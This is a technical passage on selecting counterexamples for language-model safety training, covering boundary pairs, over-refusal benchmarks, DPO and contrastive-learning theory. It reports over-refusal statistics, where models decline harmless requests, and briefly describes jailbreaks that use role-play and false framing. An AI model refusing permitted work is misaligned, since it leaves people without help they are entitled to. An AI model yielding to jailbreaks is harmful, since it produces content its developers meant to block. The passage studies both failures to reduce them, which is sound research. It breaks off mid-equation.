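# Choosing and generating counterexamples for AI safety training

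## What a counterexample is in safety training

In safety training, developers teach a language model to decline harmful requests and keep answering harmless ones. They do this mostly by collecting requests the model handles badly, pairing each with the response it should have given, and training the model on these pairs. Such a request is a counterexample, which is an input the model gets wrong, or would get wrong if it followed a plausible but overly simple rule. Developers train safety classifiers, the separate models that screen requests to a chatbot and its answers, in much the same way. The choice of counterexamples affects how safe the model becomes and how often it refuses harmless requests.

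Take two questions. One person asks how to kill a Python process, which is how programmers talk about ending a program that has got stuck. Another asks how to kill a person. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, made the second question from the first by changing as little as they could. Suppose a developer trains a model only on the second, with a refusal as the correct response. At least three rules fit: decline requests for help in hurting people, decline requests that contain the word "kill", or decline everything. Nothing in the data tells these rules apart, and the last two are simpler. Now add the Python question with a proper answer. Both crude rules fail on it, while the rule about hurting people survives. (So does a silly rule that keys on the word "person", which is why one pair never suffices.)

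The harmful question and its refusal form a harmful example. The Python question is a harmless look-alike, a request that shares words, topic or form with harmful ones but should be answered. Together they make a boundary pair, which is two similar requests, usually on the same topic, that differ mainly in what the person asks for.

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison with far more data in *WildTeaming at Scale*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, on 300,000 general instruction examples plus a large set of safety examples. One version of the safety set contained both harmful and harmless requests, and another contained only the harmful ones. They then gave each model 250 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, which use role-play and false framing to try to stop a model from refusing. The model whose safety set contained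 only harmful requests refused 136 (54.4%), while the other refused four. Leaving out the harmless requests did make the model slightly safer, since 0.2% of real jailbreaks succeeded against it, compared with 1.7% against the other model.

XSTest's 250 harmless questions are single plain sentences, and the two models refused nearly the same number of them, 25 and 22. The difference appeared on harmless requests that shared the unusual form of the harmful training examples, probably because general instruction data already contains many plain harmless questions but almost no harmless ones that look like jailbreaks.

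### Where counterexamples enter training

Counterexamples enter at four main points, and the word "negative" changes its meaning from one to the next.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given responses to given prompts. A negative here is a prompt the model should decline, and the developer supplies the refusal. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write refusals for plain harmful requests, then reused each refusal for the jailbreak versions of the same request. SFT raises the probability of the refusal but has no term that directly penalises a harmful answer. The harmful answer becomes rarer only because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one.

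Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The negative is the rejected response. For a prompt x with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the training loss is

−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π is the probability that the model now assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability before this training began, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred response gains on the rejected one. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, describe DPO as treating alignment as a classification problem, which fits: the model has to sort the better response from the worse. Boundary pairs fill the two slots in opposite ways. For the harmful request, the refusal takes the preferred slot and the harmful answer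 the rejected one. For the look-alike, the refusal is itself the negative.

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts and the model writes the responses. A reward model or a judge (a model or person that labels a request or response as harmful, harmless, refused or answered) scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The negatives are the model's own bad responses, so a prompt produces them only if the model sometimes fails on it. Several common algorithms compare a prompt's responses with one another, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses get the same score. It is therefore useful to know a prompt's harmful rate, which is the share of a model's sampled responses to that prompt that judges rate harmful.

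A safety classifier reads a request or a response and outputs a label. WildGuard, an open classifier, detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. In classifier statistics, a negative is usually a harmless item, and a false negative is a harmful request that the classifier labeled harmless. Cui and colleagues reverse this convention when they report how accurately their judges label prompts. They count "safe" as the positive class, so their false positives are harmful prompts that the judges labeled safe.

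Some classifiers are trained with contrastive learning, which shapes a model's representations, the lists of numbers it produces for each text. Training picks a reference item, called the anchor, and uses a loss that pulls the representations of matching items towards the anchor's and pushes those of other items, called negatives, away. A hard negative is one whose representation is currently very close to the anchor's. A mislabelled negative is an item that belongs with the anchor but is treated as a negative in training. In the contrastive learning literature, a mislabelled negative is also called a false negative, which is unrelated to the use of that term for a harmful request that a classifier misses.

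### Two errors

A model can fail in two ways. Harmful compliance is answering a request that it should have declined. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Over-refusal is declining a request that it should have answered; Cui and colleagues define it as refusing to help "even when a safe and plausible answer is possible". Judging a model requires both rates, as two of the models that Jiang and colleagues trained show.

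| Safety examples in training | Attack success rate, jailbreaks | Refusal rate, harmless requests that look like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Harmful half only | 0.2% | 54.4% |

Lower is better in both columns. The second model has the lowest attack success and the first has the lowest over-refusal, but the model with both halves, at 1.7% and 1.6%, is easily the best of the three overall. Without any training, a program could reach zero attack success by refusing every request, or zero over-refusal by answering every request.

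Models that refuse more harmful prompts have also tended to refuse more harmless prompts that look harmful. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates across 32 models from eight families, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. Newer models in a family usually over-refused less than their predecessors, so the tradeoff is not fixed.

Over-refusal rates on these tests are also a poor guide to how often a model refuses ordinary requests. Test builders look for prompts that models are likely to refuse because, as Cui and colleagues note, a random sample of natural prompts contains very few. A model that refuses half the prompts in a look-alike test may refuse hardly any everyday requests.

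Measured over-refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Röttger and colleagues sorted responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Partial refusals include replies that scold the user for "killing time" at an airport and then suggest ways to pass it. The original Llama 2 chat model, with its default system prompt, fully refused 38% of their harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is 38% or nearly 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats some partial answers as successes. Its "useful safety rate" credits responses that help while avoiding anything harmful, whether or not the prompt was harmful. On its harmless test prompts, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a compliance rate of 87.5% and a useful safety rate of 99.7%.

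Much of the evidence on counterexamples comes from a few collections:

- XSTest has 250 harmless questions of ten types, such as figures of speech, video games and historical events, plus 200 harmful contrasts that its makers wrote by small edits.
- OR-Bench has 80,000 machine-written harmless look-alikes, a subset of about 1,000 that several leading models of 2024 refused, and 600 harmful prompts that catch models which answer everything.
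- WildJailbreak, the dataset of Jiang and colleagues, has about 262,000 prompts with responses: 50,050 plain harmful requests, 50,050 plain harmless ones, 82,728 harmful jailbreaks and 78,706 harmless requests in jailbreak style.
- FalseReject has about 15,000 harmless look-alikes with model answers for training and another 1,100 for testing.

XSTest and OR-Bench contain prompts only, and their makers meant them as tests. WildJailbreak and FalseReject supply the responses that SFT needs.

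### From near misses to contrast sets

The idea that a learner needs examples just outside a category is much older than language models. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, Patrick Winston (1970) had a program learn simple concepts from scenes of children's blocks. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes how the program learned what an arch is. The teacher first shows it two upright blocks with a third across the top, and the program stores a description of the parts and their relations under the name "arch". The teacher then shows it the same blocks with the uprights pushed together and says that this is not an arch. The program compares the two descriptions, finds that the uprights now touch, and adds a rule that they must not. In the third scene, also not an arch, the uprights don't support the top block,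 so the program adds a rule that they must. The fourth scene is an arch with a wedge on top, so the program loosens its description to allow any prism as the top.

Winston, explaining the program to MIT students in 2010, called the two non-arches near misses. They work because each differs from the stored description in only one kind of way, so the program can identify that difference as the reason the example is not an arch. A heap of rubble is not an arch either, but it differs in so many ways that the program could not isolate the ones that mattered. Minsky and Papert warned that presenting examples in a bad order could send the program "irreparably off the track".

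Neural networks do not learn a definite rule from one example, a contrast Winston drew himself. They learn whatever features predict the label across thousands of examples, including accidental ones. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) applied the near miss to neural networks. They paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that negative reviews became positive, or the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. A small network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of original test reviews but only 55.7% of rewritten ones. Trained on rewritten reviews alone, it scored 62.5% on originals and 89.1% on rewrites. Trained on both, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on rewrites. A film's genre helped predict the verdict in the original reviews, and the rewrites broke that link because each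 kept the genre and changed the verdict. BERT, a larger pretrained model, lost less accuracy on rewritten reviews, but its accuracy dropped by more than 30 points on a similar test of whether one sentence follows from another.

The result for training on rewrites alone is relevant to safety. The network needed both sides of each pair, so near misses did not help simply because they were cleverer examples.

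Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used the same kind of edit for testing. Given a test item x with the correct label y, a contrast set is a sample of items x′ within a small distance of x, usually chosen so that their correct label y′ differs from y. No formula measures that distance well for language, so experts in each task judged it. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues also proposed a stricter score, contrast consistency, which counts a set as passed only if the model gets every item in it right. On boundary pairs, a program that refuses everything and one that answers everything would both get a contrast consistency of zero.

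Gardner and colleagues regard contrast sets as almost the opposite of adversarial examples. An adversarial example alters the input to change the model's decision without changing the correct answer. A jailbreak does this, since the disguised request is still harmful. In a contrast set, as in a boundary pair, the alteration changes the correct answer. Safety training needs both methods, and WildJailbreak includes both harmful and harmless disguised requests.

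They also advised against choosing items by watching a model fail, since the set then reflects that model's quirks. Safety researchers have often ignored this advice. The hard subset of OR-Bench consists of prompts that particular models refused, and Zhang and colleagues kept a candidate prompt only if at least one model in their pool refused it. Selecting prompts this way makes sense for a developer who wants to repair one model and so cares about its quirks, but not for one who wants a test that stays useful for later models. On either kind of test, a good score proves less than a bad one, because contrast sets can reveal a misplaced boundary but cannot confirm that the boundary is right everywhere else.

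### Difficulty, diversity and labelling error

Difficulty is how often the current model gets a counterexample wrong. It is measured by the harmful rate for a harmful prompt, and by the share of sampled responses that refuse for a harmless look-alike. Difficulty depends on both the prompt and the model. The original Llama 2 chat model refused more than a third of the harmless questions in XSTest, but Cui and colleagues reported in 2024 that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of them.

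Diversity is how many different ways of going wrong a set covers, and a set's size is a poor guide to it. Zhang and colleagues compared collections using Self-BLEU, a score that rises as prompts repeat one another's wording. The 80,000 prompts of OR-Bench scored 0.35, which makes them more repetitive than the 250 handwritten questions of XSTest, which scored 0.21. Near misses and boundary pairs are both made by small edits, which can also limit variety. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. In some settings, their looser machine rewrites trained better sentiment classifiers than careful human edits did.

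Labelling errors can affect either the request or the response. A harmful prompt can end up among the harmless prompts that resemble it. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the OR-Bench prompts their judges passed as safe are harmful. Jiang and colleagues removed every refusal from an existing instruction dataset after finding some responses that began by refusing and then complied.

Selecting for difficulty can magnify a small rate of label errors. Suppose 1,000 prompts are labeled "harmless" but 18 are actually harmful, and a good model refuses 2% of harmless prompts and 90% of harmful ones. It will refuse about 20 of the harmless prompts and 16 of the harmful ones. If a developer keeps only the refused prompts, treating each refusal as a mistake, nearly half the labels in the resulting set will be wrong. Training on that set would teach the model to answer requests it was right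 to decline.

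## What contrastive learning says about negative examples

Selecting for difficulty also concentrates label errors in contrastive learning, and the effect follows from a short formula. Much contrastive learning trains a network without labels. A typical experiment crops and recolours a photograph to make two altered copies. One copy is the anchor, and the other is the positive, whose representation should end up close to the anchor's. Copies of other photographs are the negatives. Nobody checks that the negatives differ in kind from the anchor, so a photograph of one beagle can easily become a negative for a photograph of another. After training, researchers freeze the network, fit a simple classifier to its representations using labeled photographs, and report that classifier's accuracy.

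### The push on each negative

The usual loss is called InfoNCE. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) defines it for one positive and K negatives, which the experimenter draws independently of the anchor and positive. Write s₊ for the similarity between the anchor and the positive, and sⱼ for the similarity between the anchor and negative j. Both are cosine similarities, which run from −1 to 1. The loss is

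L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Z ], where Z = exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)

and τ is a positive number called the temperature. The fraction inside the logarithm is the positive's share of a softmax, a formula that turns a list of scores into shares adding up to one. The loss is close to zero when the positive has nearly the whole share.

To see what this does to a negative, rewrite the loss as L = −s₊/τ + log Z. Training reduces the loss by following its slope, so the slope with respect to sⱼ measures how hard training pushes negative j away from the anchor. Only log Z contains sⱼ, and differentiating it gives

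∂L/∂sⱼ = (1/τ) · exp(sⱼ/τ) / Z = pⱼ/τ

where pⱼ is negative j's share of the softmax. The push on a negative is therefore its share divided by the temperature. The same calculation for the positive gives a slope of −(1 − p₊)/τ, which is a pull towards the anchor. *Dynamically Scaled Temperature in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) sets out both results. The quantity 1 − p₊ is the share that the positive fails to get, which *Diversity Is All You Need for Contrastive Learning* (2025) calls the "positive-miss". Because the shares add up to one, the pushes on all the negatives together exactly equal the pull on the positive.

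Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.8 and three negatives have similarities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.0.

| Item | Similarity | Share at τ = 0.1 | Push at τ = 0.1 | Share at τ = 0.5 | Push at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 72.7% | – | 41.9% | – |
| Hardest negative | 0.7 | 26.8% | 2.68 | 34.3% | 0.69 |
| Middle negative | 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 15.4% | 0.31 |
| Easiest negative | 0.0 | 0.02% | 0.002 | 8.5% | 0.17 |

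The hardest negative receives about 98% of the total push on negatives at a temperature of 0.1, and about 59% at 0.5. The ratio between the pushes on two negatives is exp((sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ), where sᵢ and sⱼ are their similarities and τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, a single negative at similarity 0.7 therefore receives as much push as roughly 1,100 negatives at similarity 0.0 combined.

If the hardest negative is mislabelled and actually belongs with the anchor, 98% of the push on negatives at the lower temperature is wrong. The loss pulls the anchor towards one member of its class with a strength of 2.73 and pushes it away from another with a strength of 2.68. The pull and push nearly cancel for the features the two members share, so the network learns mainly from what distinguishes them, which may be only the lighting. A closer match makes this worse. If the mislabelled item had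 a similarity of 0.9, the push on it would rise from 2.7 to 7.3, out of a maximum of 10.

The temperature thus sets how much of the learning comes from the hardest items. According to *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020), as the temperature approaches zero the loss responds only to the nearest negative, and very low temperatures badly damage performance. As the temperature grows without limit, the loss pushes every negative equally, whatever its similarity. A simple loss of that second kind did worse on its own but became competitive when trained on deliberately selected hard negatives. The benefit therefore seems to come from focusing on hard items, and the softmax is just a convenient way to do that. *Asymptotic and Finite-Time Guarantees for Langevin-Based Temperature Annealing in InfoNCE* (2026) treats the shares as a Gibbs distribution from physics, in which cooling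 a system concentrates it in its lowest-energy state, which here corresponds to the item most similar to the anchor.

The temperature can also vary between negatives. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) assigns a lower temperature, and so a stronger push, to negatives that probably come from the same domain as the anchor. A domain is a source or style of data, such as photographs or sketches. If the anchor and the negatives pushed hardest from it are all sketches, the network can't separate them by style. Boundary pairs in safety training similarly keep the topic fixed so that the model can't separate them by topic.

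### Selecting harder negatives on purpose

The softmax only weights the negatives it receives, and if the experimenter draws them at random, most will be easy. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, changed the draw itself. They wanted negatives that truly differ in class from the anchor and that the network currently represents as similar to it. If p(x⁻) is the ordinary probability of drawing an item x⁻, they replace it with

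q(x⁻) ∝ exp(β · similarity(x, x⁻)) · p(x⁻)

restricted to items whose class differs from that of the anchor x. The number β sets the hardness. (It has nothing to do with the β in DPO.) At β = 0 every eligible item keeps its ordinary chance. With the three negatives from the example above and equal ordinary chances, β = 5 would draw the hardest one 86% of the time, the middle one 12% and the easiest 3%. At β = 10 the figure for the hardest is 98%, the same as its share of the push at a temperature of 0.1, since β now does the work of 1/τ.

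A hard negative is drawn more often and receives a larger push each time, so its expected influence grows roughly as exp((β + 1/τ) · similarity). In practice, Robinson and colleagues still draw negatives at random and weight each one's contribution accordingly, which takes two extra lines of code. Without labels, they cannot restrict negatives to other classes exactly, so they use an approximate correction for mislabelled negatives.

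As β grows without limit, the method approaches a contest in which an opponent always supplies the worst possible true negative for each anchor. Robinson and colleagues proved that, in this case and with unlimited negatives, the best representation places every item in a class at the same point on a sphere. The points for different classes are arranged to make the average squared distance from each to its nearest neighbour as large as possible, which is a version of the problem of packing balls on a sphere. They also showed that a network close to this optimum classifies well using only the nearest class point. This guarantee relies on the opponent never supplying a mislabelled negative.

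Hard sampling produced moderate gains in their experiments. With 510 negatives per anchor, it was more accurate than SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, by 7.3 percentage points on the image dataset STL10 and by 3 points on CIFAR-100. On tinyImageNet, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.0%. On CIFAR-10, a small gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew. For sentences, the method matched or beat its baseline on five of six tasks, mostly by a point or less. The clearer benefit was faster training. On STL10, the network needed 60 passes through the data to reach the accuracy that SimCLR reached in 400.

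On images, accuracy rose and then fell as β, which controls how hard the negatives are, increased. To test whether examples wrongly treated as negatives caused the fall, Robinson and colleagues used class labels to choose the positives, which also makes their correction for such examples much more accurate. Accuracy then rose with β and levelled off without falling, so the earlier fall came largely from these examples. Gradually lowering β to zero during training made its starting value matter less.

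Older methods handled the problem more crudely. The review *Negative Sampling for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2022) describes FaceNet, a face-recognition system that selected "semi-hard" negatives, the ones nearest to the anchor that are still farther from it than the positive is. In the worked example, this rule would keep the negative at 0.7 and discard one at 0.9. The rule uses only similarity, which cannot distinguish mislabelled negatives from true ones, so it discards some of the most useful true negatives along with the mislabelled ones.

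### Which negatives a network needs

Robinson and colleagues changed the weights on all negatives at once, so their results do not show which part of the similarity range mattered. Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, measured the effect of removing parts of that range. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with MoCo v2, a method that keeps a long queue of recent representations to serve as negatives. At each training step, they ranked the negatives by similarity to the current anchor and deleted those in a chosen band. They repeated most runs three times.

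Cai and colleagues found that training on only the hardest 5% of negatives brought accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points of training on all of them. Training on only the next hardest 5% lowered accuracy by 15 points, and training on only the 5% after that lowered it by 47. Training on all of the easiest 95% gave accuracy about 5 points below the full set. They concluded that the hardest 5% are both necessary and sufficient, and that the other 95% are neither.

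"Necessary" may be too strong, since a network trained on everything except the hardest 5% of negatives lost only about 5 points. Cai and colleagues also found that a network trained only on the next-hardest band, from 90% to 95%, lost 15 points, so adding all the easier negatives helped. Easy examples could therefore still help a developer who has few hard ones, though a developer with plenty of hard examples may need few easy ones.

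The effect reversed for the hardest 0.1% of negatives. Removing them improved accuracy at low temperatures. Cai and colleagues then used ImageNet's labels, which were not part of the training, to identify which of these negatives had reduced accuracy.

| Negatives removed | Accuracy at τ = 0.07 | Accuracy at τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 67.5% |
| Hardest 0.1% | 66.3% | 67.6% |
| Only those in the hardest 0.1% that share the anchor's class | 66.4% | 67.7% |
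| Only those in the hardest 0.1% from other classes | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| All negatives that share the anchor's class | 66.6% | 68.1% |

At the lower temperature, the whole gain came from removing the mislabeled part of the hardest 0.1%. Removing the correctly labeled part lowered accuracy by about a point, so even the most difficult true negatives were useful. At 0.2, the method's default temperature, removing the hardest 0.1% changed accuracy by less than the variation between runs. This fits the formula, because a higher temperature gives the hardest items a smaller share of the push.

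Mislabelled negatives were also much more common in the hardest 5% than among the rest, as were negatives from closely related classes, such as other breeds of dog. Cai and colleagues measured relatedness with WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, but did not test whether this relatedness makes hard negatives useful. Closely related negatives were not always hard. Some were among the very easiest, because the network had learned to place them on nearly the opposite side of the sphere from the anchor.

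Cai and colleagues showed that a training step can ignore 95% of the negatives available to it. This is a much weaker claim than that someone could delete 95% of a dataset before training starts, because they recalculated difficulty for each anchor at every step. An image that they ignored for one anchor could be among the hardest 5% for the next, and the ranking changed as the network learned.

### How many negatives

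If the hardest few percent of negatives account for most of the learning, then drawing more negatives should help, because a larger draw contains more hard ones. But it also contains more mislabelled ones. *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model that most later theory uses. In this model, every item belongs to a hidden class. The anchor and positive come from the same class, and each negative comes from a class drawn at random. If that class happens to be the anchor's own, the negative is mislabelled, which is called a class collision.

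With one negative, and with t as the probability of a collision, the loss splits into two parts:

L = t · L(same class) + (1 − t) · L(different classes)

Training can reduce the second part by separating the classes, but it can't reduce the first below a fixed minimum. In the first part, the positive and the negative come from the same distribution, so no representation can reliably place one closer to the anchor. In practice, the first part also penalises a representation for any variation within a class. Arora and colleagues showed that the weight on this variation grows with the number of negatives k, roughly as k divided by the number of classes when k is small. In their experiments on images and Wikipedia sentences, adding negatives stopped helping after a point.

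Collisions are more frequent when classes differ in size. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) draws negatives at random in the same way but from unequal classes, so the chance that a negative collides with its anchor equals the frequency of the anchor's class. If a third of the data belongs to one class, a third of the negatives for its members are mislabelled.

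Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, argued that the first few negatives bring a benefit they call coverage, which Arora and colleagues' analysis had missed. They compare two representations. One merges the classes in pairs, so it can't distinguish a class from its twin. The other separates every class but is a little noisy. With few negatives, the twin of the anchor's class rarely appears among them, so the merged representation is rarely penalised and has the lower contrastive loss. With more negatives, the twin appears often enough that the noisy representation has the lower loss. With a very large number, nearly every draw includes a collision (a negative from the anchor's own class), which penalises the noisy representation for its noise, and the merged one again has the lower loss.

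For N classes of equal size, the chance that at least one of k negatives collides is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ. Ash and colleagues proved an upper limit on later classification error that contains the factor

1 / ( k · (1 − 1/N)ᵏ )

As k rises, the coverage term (the k in the denominator) lowers the limit and the collision term raises it. The two balance when k is about N, so the best number of negatives by this account is roughly the number of classes. At that point about 63% of draws already contain a mislabelled negative, so choosing the best k means tolerating a good deal of error for the sake of coverage.

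In most systems, the number of negatives rises automatically with the batch size, the number of examples the network processes in one step. Ash and colleagues varied the two separately. On sentences from up to 3,029 Wikipedia articles, with each article as a class, accuracy rose quickly up to about 50 negatives and eventually declined slightly. The best number of negatives grew with the number of articles. Using the labels to remove collisions improved accuracy by 1.5% with 200 articles and 1,000 negatives, and eliminated most of the decline. Their results on images were much less consistent. On photographs of house numbers, the number of negatives made almost no difference.

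Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath (2022), in *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?*, disputed the idea of an unavoidable tradeoff, since an upper limit on error can rise while the error itself does not. They proved that with separate classes of equal size, the representation with the lowest possible loss is the same for any number of negatives, so extra negatives do no harm if training finds it. For unequal classes, they only conjectured that the error never rises. Their simulations were mostly consistent with this. Of 28 curves, 22 fell throughout and six wavered, and they attributed the wavering to numerical imprecision. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose steadily as the number of negatives increased from one to 512, even though a random draw of 512 from the dataset's ten equal classes would include about 51 mislabelled negatives.

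The two positions conflict less than the titles suggest. Awasthi and colleagues describe the best possible outcome of training, and accept that real training may not reach it or that a real network may be unable to represent it. They also point out that the declines reported by others were only 1 to 2%, which might be noise. Everyone agrees that the first negatives help a great deal. *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025) analyses the point where the average slope of the loss is zero and offers this as a reason why the method usually needs many negatives or long training. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that the expected push on a particular pair is at least as large in a smaller batch as in a larger one. The softmax formula suggests the same, since fewer items share the same total. A mistake in a small batch can therefore have more influence.

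All of this concerns negatives drawn at random, where the rate of mislabelling stays the same as the number of negatives grows. Selecting negatives by difficulty raises that rate. In a training set, a large random collection of negatives with a few errors is probably less dangerous than a small collection chosen for difficulty.

### What hard negatives do to the representation

In Awasthi and colleagues' proof, the best representation has a structure that researchers call neural collapse. All items in a class map to the same point, and the similarity between any two of the C class points is −1/(C − 1). With three classes, the points form an equilateral triangle. With 100 classes, the similarity is about −0.01, so the classes are almost at right angles to each other. Despite the similar name, dimensional collapse is a failure, in which the class points spread out in only a few of the available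 directions and end up crowded together.

Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning*, asked how hard negatives affect which of the two a network reaches. They proved that when labels guarantee true negatives and the classes are equally common, neural collapse minimises the loss at every level of hardness, so in theory hard negatives should make no difference to the final result.

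Hard negatives did not change the optimum, but in practice they helped an ordinary training algorithm reach it. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with 256 negatives per anchor, using the exponential weighting of Robinson and colleagues. With random negatives, the network suffered dimensional collapse and its loss stopped at 0.338, above the theoretical minimum of 0.3105. With hard negatives at β = 5, the loss reached 0.3106. Classification accuracy at β = 5 and β = 10 was more than 40 percentage points higher than with random negatives.

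The size of that gain reflects an unusual set-up. To match their theory, Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues chose positives by class label and did not use the standard image alterations, such as cropping and recolouring, and the baseline did badly. Robinson and colleagues gained 3 points on the same dataset with the standard alterations. When Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues used those alterations, no level of hardness produced neural collapse. They caution that neural collapse on training data does not guarantee better performance on new data.

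Another of their experiments isolates the effect of mislabelled negatives by further training a network that was already very close to neural collapse. When labels excluded collisions, the network stayed close to collapse even at β = 30, with the similarities between class points differing from the ideal by 0.001 on average. Without labels, it stayed close at β = 5, but at β = 30 the average difference rose to 0.586. Slow or unlucky training can't explain the gap, because both runs started from a good solution. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that high hardness makes collisions more likely, which fits what Cai and colleagues found in the hardest 0.1%.

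The variety of the negatives mattered as well as their difficulty. With 100 classes, batches of 32 images did not produce neural collapse at any level of hardness, but batches of 64 did at some levels. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a batch of 32 contains too few classes to compare an anchor with.

### What carries over to safety training

Some developers train safety classifiers with contrastive losses, and the formulas apply directly to that training. Most safety training uses SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, so the theory's relevance there depends on how much of it holds for other losses.

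DPO is the safety training method most similar to contrastive learning. With a single negative, InfoNCE simplifies to −log σ((s₊ − s₋)/τ), which has the same form as the DPO loss. The prompt serves as the anchor, the preferred response as the positive, and the rejected response as the negative. DPO replaces similarity with the logarithm of the ratio between a response's current probability and its probability when training began, and replaces 1/τ with β. Like InfoNCE, DPO therefore pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round, and barely pushes on pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. If a developer mistakenly marks a refusal as the preferred response to a harmless look-alike of a harmful prompt, and training has so far made the answer more likely, the mislabeled pair gets close to the maximum push.

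SFT also weights examples by difficulty, though less steeply. If the model can only refuse or answer, the slope of −log P(refusal) with respect to the log-odds of refusing has magnitude 1 − P(refusal), which is the harmful rate. In a batch of 95 harmful prompts with a harmful rate of 1% and five with a rate of 90%, the five difficult prompts supply about 83% of the total push. But the examples do not compete for shares of a softmax as they do in InfoNCE, and each can contribute at most 1. A mislabelled prompt among those five would account for about a sixth of the push, compared with 98% in the worked example. The kind of concentrated damage that Cai and colleagues measured should therefore be milder in SFT, unless the developer has already selected the dataset for difficulty.

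The link between difficulty and mislabelling holds for any loss, and it gets stronger as the model improves. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong. If the model errs on 10% of prompts, whatever their labels, about 8% of its disagreements with the labels are label errors. If it errs on 1% of prompts, half of its disagreements are label errors. The same filter on the same data therefore becomes less reliable with each round of training.

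Coverage also has a counterpart in safety training. A model that treats questions about killing a process and killing a person as the same kind of request is like the representation that merges twin classes. Training doesn't penalize the model for this until the data includes both kinds of question with different correct responses. Random harmless prompts rarely include harmless look-alikes of harmful requests, so developers have to write or generate them on purpose.

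The theory fits less well in other respects. SFT on refusals has no anchor. InfoNCE penalises a network that maps everything to one point, because all items then get equal shares. In the worked example, this would raise the loss at the lower temperature from 0.32 to log 4, or 1.39. Xu and colleagues note that if training only pulled positives together, the distance between any two items would shrink towards zero. SFT on harmful examples alone has a similar problem, because a model that refuses everything fits the data perfectly. The model trained on only WildJailbreak's harmful half over-refused, though not to that extreme. Adding harmless examples with proper answers penalises blanket refusal, but the loss still does not require any particular distance between the two kinds of request. We can therefore learn little about a model trained this way from the results about ideal geometry.

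Harm labels are also less clear-cut than the labels in these experiments. A photograph of a beagle shows a beagle whoever labels it, but whether a request is harmful depends on a developer's policy, and two developers can reasonably disagree. A dataset labelled correctly under last year's policy can contain hundreds of errors under this year's. Even under a fixed policy, the text of a request sometimes doesn't determine its label. A question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller may come from a nurse or from someone in danger. The cleanest theorems, those of Awasthi and colleagues and of Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, assume that classes never overlap. A representation maps each sentence to a single point, so the ideal these theorems describe does not exist for requests like this.

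The largest difference is who chooses the test inputs. Arora and colleagues assume that test items come from the same classes and distributions as the training data, and the later experiments report average accuracy on a fixed test set. An attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails, and can keep looking after the developer has stopped training. The worst-case opponent in Robinson and colleagues' theory can choose only from the kinds of items already in the data, so it can't stand in for an attacker. An attacker may need only one style of request that is rare or absent in the training data, and failures on that style would barely change average accuracy.

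## How refusal spreads from harmful requests to harmless ones

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no anchor and no negatives, but training a model to refuse one request still changes its chance of refusing others, because every request passes through the same weights. A short equation gives the size of that change, and it explains much of what researchers found in 2026 when they traced over-refusal to harmful training examples.

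### How one example changes the answer to another

A language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Write J(x) for the table of how much each score at prompt x responds to each weight, and G(x, y) for the slope of the loss with respect to those scores when the target response is y. One training step on x then affects a different prompt x′ as follows:

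1. The step changes the weights by −η J(x)ᵀ G(x, y), where η is the learning rate.
2. The new weights change the scores at x′ by J(x′) times that amount.
3. The softmax at x′ turns the new scores into new probabilities.

Together these give the learning-dynamics equation, which is accurate when the step is small:

Δ log π(·|x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y), with K(x′, x) = J(x′) J(x)ᵀ

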